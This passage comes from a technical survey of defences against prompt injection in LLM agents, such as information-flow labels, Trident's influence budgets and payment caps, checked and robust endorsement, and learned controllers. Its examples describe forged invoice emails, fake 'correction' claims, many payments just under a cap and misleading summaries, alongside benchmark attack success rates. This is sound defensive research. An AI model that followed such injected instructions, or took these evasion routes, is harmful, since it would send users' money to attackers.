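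Small answers can also add up. A 20-digit account number contains $\log_2 10^{20} \approx 66.4$ bits, so the answers to 67 yes-or-no questions are enough to carry it from an email to the planner. A planner working as intended would have little need to ask those questions, but ruling them out requires a limit on the total information in the answers, not just on the size of each one.

The order of the steps matters when a program enforces the list. In the programming language of Garby and colleagues, the program first endorses a copy of the answer, then compares the copy with the list and releases it only if it matches. Otherwise, the program keeps the original answer with its untrusted label. If the program checked the original answer first, the endorsement would have no effect, because in this language any decision based on untrusted information is itself untrusted. The list has to be fixed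 in advance, because an attacker who could add entries could get any answer released as trusted.

Garby and colleagues point out that account numbers and amounts have too many possible values to fit on a short list. The assistant can learn from a limited answer that an invoice has arrived, but not that the amount is €1,840.

### Trident's caps and budgets

*Trident* (November 2026) combines limited answers with a cap on untrusted amounts. Its planner never reads untrusted text. A second model reads that text but has no tools. A third writes the task's policy using only the user's request, the tool definitions and the administrator's standing rules. A monitor made of ordinary code checks everything the three models produce.

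The policy model finishes before any model opens an email, so it has no information about which supplier to pay. It therefore selects the single-use rule that allows a payment of up to 5,000 dollars to a vendor on file, and leaves the account number as a blank, $\theta$. When the agent later looks up the vendor, the monitor fills in $\theta$. It also records the tool, record and field the value came from, so the same string from another source cannot fill the blank.

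The amount stays hidden from the planner, which passes it to the payment tool by name. The monitor accepts it because the rule allows an untrusted amount under the cap. An account number from the email would fail the administrator's rules, and the monitor would refuse the payment without asking the user. This protects the firm even if the user would have approved it.

Two budgets limit what the planner can learn from untrusted data. Each answer uses part of the influence budget $\beta$: one bit for yes or no, $\log_2 k$ bits for a choice among $k$ categories, and $\log_2(N+1)$ bits for a count from 0 to $N$. Learning whether a call or query succeeded reduces the feedback budget $\sigma$ by one bit if the outcome could depend on hidden data. The amount deducted is the same whatever the answer is.

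Suppose the planner asks whether an email contains an invoice and which of three vendors sent it. The answers cost $1 + \log_2 3 \approx 2.58$ bits. If $\beta$ is exactly that and $\sigma$ is 2, an attacker can choose among at most

$$2^{\beta+\sigma} = 2 \times 3 \times 2^2 = 24$$

traces, where a trace here covers the planner's proposals, the monitor's replies and the calls that ran. The designers proved this bound and checked the proof in Lean. It holds for fixed trusted inputs, fixed random choices by the models and fixed decisions by the user. With both budgets at zero, the attacker cannot change the trace at all, which is a form of noninterference. A second theorem guarantees that every call that runs complies with the administrator's rules, even if the user approved it.

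The bound counts traces without ranking them by severity, so the worst of the 24 may be very harmful. It also leaves out values hidden from the planner. The invoice amount, for example, uses none of either budget, so only the cap limits how much an attacker can add.

In practice the number of traces is large. The median run on the designers' own benchmark used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. A task with budgets of 19 bits of influence and 5 bits of feedback allows $2^{24}$ traces, or about 17 million. The designers set the budgets too high to affect their main results, and credit those results to hidden values, the policy and user review.

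That benchmark, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them the right plan depends on the text that contains the attack. The table shows results under attack for two of the four models, assuming the user grants every request for approval. The tests use older models because the newest ones resist most of these attacks on their own.

| System | GPT-4.1: tasks completed | GPT-4.1: attacks that succeeded | Claude Sonnet 4.5: tasks completed | Claude Sonnet 4.5: attacks that succeeded |
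|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES without approvals | 5.1% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

The designers also counted an attack as stopped if the user saw a request that named the attacker's target, assuming the user would refuse it. By that measure, no attack on this benchmark succeeded against *Trident* with any model. The assumption is generous, because if users missed hostile requests as often as Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands, their refusals would lower the highest success rate among the four models only from 4.8% to about 4%. If the user granted every request, an attack that presented a false value as a correction to the action the user wanted succeeded even more often, 10.0% of the time with GPT-4.1.

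Most of the successful attacks came from tasks in which the agent's actions depend on instructions in the email, because a hostile action then looks like another part of the task. When the request was as open as "do what this email says" and the user approved everything, attacks succeeded 13.9% to 27.8% of the time. No policy can reliably determine from such a request what the user wanted.

### Repeated payments below the cap

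A cap on each payment does not stop an attacker from collecting many payments just under the cap. *Trident* counts the payments within a task, allows one, and sends a second to the user for review. The count restarts with the next task.

Even a daily limit that counts payments across all tasks allows large losses. Under the bookkeeping firm's limits of €2,000 per payment and €5,000 per day, a dishonest supplier in the ledger could collect two payments of €1,999 and one of €1,002 every day. Over 20 working days, these payments would total €100,000, and each would comply with the policy. A monthly limit for each supplier, based on what the firm normally buys from it, would reduce the loss much further than a lower cap on single payments.

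### Corroboration

The firm can avoid trusting the amount in the email if it has another record to compare it with. Suppose staff enter each purchase order in a file that outsiders cannot edit:

```
claimed = amount_from_email()
order   = read_purchase_order(supplier)
if claimed == order.total and not order.paid:
    pay(order.account, order.total)
```

The payment uses the trusted copy of the amount, so the email can affect only whether and when the firm pays. The check on `order.paid` stops a forged email from triggering the same payment twice. If the firm instead accepted any amount up to 5% above the order, to allow for delivery charges, an attacker could add €92 to the €1,840 invoice.

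This pattern is older than language models. In *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, Askarov and Myers (2011) describe a server that holds new data until an embargo ends and lets the requester supply the time. If the server accepts this time without checking it, anyone can get the data early by claiming a later date. A checked endorsement treats the claimed time as trusted only after testing that it is in the past. Askarov and Myers judge such a program by how much influence the endorsement gives the attacker. In the purchase-order program, that influence is one bit per order.

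For many invoices, the firm has no record to check the amount against. An electricity bill, for example, depends on a meter reading that the firm may never have recorded. If the supplier signed its invoices digitally, a valid signature would show that someone with the supplier's private key had signed that exact text. A stranger without the key could not invent an amount. But a signature cannot show that the supplier charged the right amount, or that nobody stole the key. The signature on an old invoice also stays valid, so the monitor has to record which invoice numbers the firm has paid in case one is submitted again.

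### Learned judgement

Developers cannot write a matching rule for every kind of document. *PROVISO* describes a controller that uses examples to learn when outside content may support an action. In its main example, the user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains an instruction to pay account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but not the recipient.

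Instead of giving the controller this rule, the developers train its small neural network on past decisions with known outcomes. The network compares four pieces of text, each marked by its role: trusted information such as the user's request, external information such as the invoice, the action the agent proposes, and an alternative, which may be a refusal or another way of continuing the task. It estimates how safe and useful the proposed action and the alternative would be, and chooses the better one.

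On AgentDojo, attacks against this controller succeeded 0.28% of the time, and the agent completed 85.4% of tasks under attack. The designers also built a payment task in which the ledger links and payment notes disagreed with the authorised invoice in a quarter of cases. On this task, the agent scored 88.5% for usefulness and made unsafe transfers in fewer than 0.4% of cases. These results are good, but they are error rates for particular attacks. The designers did not test attacks adapted to the controller, and they trained it separately for each benchmark.

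The invariant is no longer guaranteed if a trained model, rather than a fixed rule applied to labels, can permit a high-impact call. A firm can keep the guarantee by allowing the model to block calls but not to permit them. The monitor would first block every payment to an untrusted account. The model could then block some of the remaining payments, but it could not restore one the monitor had blocked. Its mistakes might prevent legitimate tasks from being completed or let some overcharging through, but they could not send money to an untrusted account.

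Replacing a human approver with a model is different, because human approvers also make mistakes. Anthropic reports that its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where the testers refused 13.6%. In an outside test with 720 attempts, no injection succeeded against Claude models running with the check. That test provides little evidence about the check, since attacks on the same models without it succeeded only 0.09% of the time. Anthropic has also added a category of actions that the check should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside server. This rule is still not an invariant, because it depends on a classifier recognising that an action belongs to the category.

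### Who controls the endorsement?

Any endorsement is dangerous if an attacker can trigger it. Suppose a program endorses the amount on an invoice whenever the sender calls the email a correction. Anyone can write "correction" in an email, so a stranger can trigger the endorsement. Robust endorsement requires that an attacker not control which data the system endorses or when.

Garby and colleagues designed a language that enforces part of this automatically. In that language, an endorsement can never make a value more trusted than the decision to endorse it. In the "correction" example, the decision depends on an untrusted email, so the amount stays untrusted. Even if an attacker persuades a model to write code full of endorsements, those endorsements have no effect as long as the code is labelled untrusted.

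A chain of endorsements can defeat this protection. Suppose a program endorses an email by mistake and then passes it to the model that writes the next program. The new program counts as trusted even though the attacker may in effect have written it, so any endorsement in it fully applies. To block such chains, Garby and colleagues make each endorsement add an extra mark to the value, and the program stops if it tries to endorse a value that already has the mark.

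The mark also lets a policy distinguish endorsed data from data that was always trusted. The firm could accept an endorsed amount in a payment but require an unmarked account number for any change to the ledger. The method does not yet have a complete theory. Two programs can produce identical results with identical labels even though only one lets the attacker decide whether an endorsement happens, so nobody can test for robustness by comparing results alone.

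PRUDENTIA mostly meets the requirement, because its planner requests an endorsement while its context is still trusted. An attacker can still affect the timing of the request, because an email that makes the quarantined model fail may cause the planner to make one.

*Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) defines a companion condition, transparent endorsement, under which secrets must not influence what a system endorses. It guards against attackers who submit data they cannot read, such as a copy of a rival's sealed bid.

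Robust endorsement limits an attacker's influence over the decision to endorse a value, but not over the value itself. The banking agent built by Garby and colleagues can endorse an account number from a file when the user has asked it to pay the bill in that file. The endorsement is robust because the planner selects that field for endorsement before reading any outside data, but anyone who can edit the file can still change where the money goes.

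### Harm that needs no exception

Some attacks succeed without a high-impact call that the policy forbids. When a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a named person, the policy that Costa and colleagues use allows the message, even though its text depends entirely on what strangers wrote.

If the emails include the forged one, the summary may tell the firm's manager that a supplier has moved to a new bank and list the "updated" account number. The message goes to the right person, contains nothing secret and comes from an assistant the manager relies on. The assistant could also repeat the false details in its final answer to the bookkeeper, and FIDES treats that answer as harmless by default. *Trident* lists misleading summaries among the attacks it does not stop.

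Requiring trusted text in every message would prevent this, but would also stop the assistant from summarising outside email. A milder measure is to keep the label visible to the reader, for example by quoting the claim about the new account and naming the address it came from. That helps only if the manager checks with the supplier. Otherwise the attacker's account number may end up in the ledger, where the monitor will treat it as trusted.
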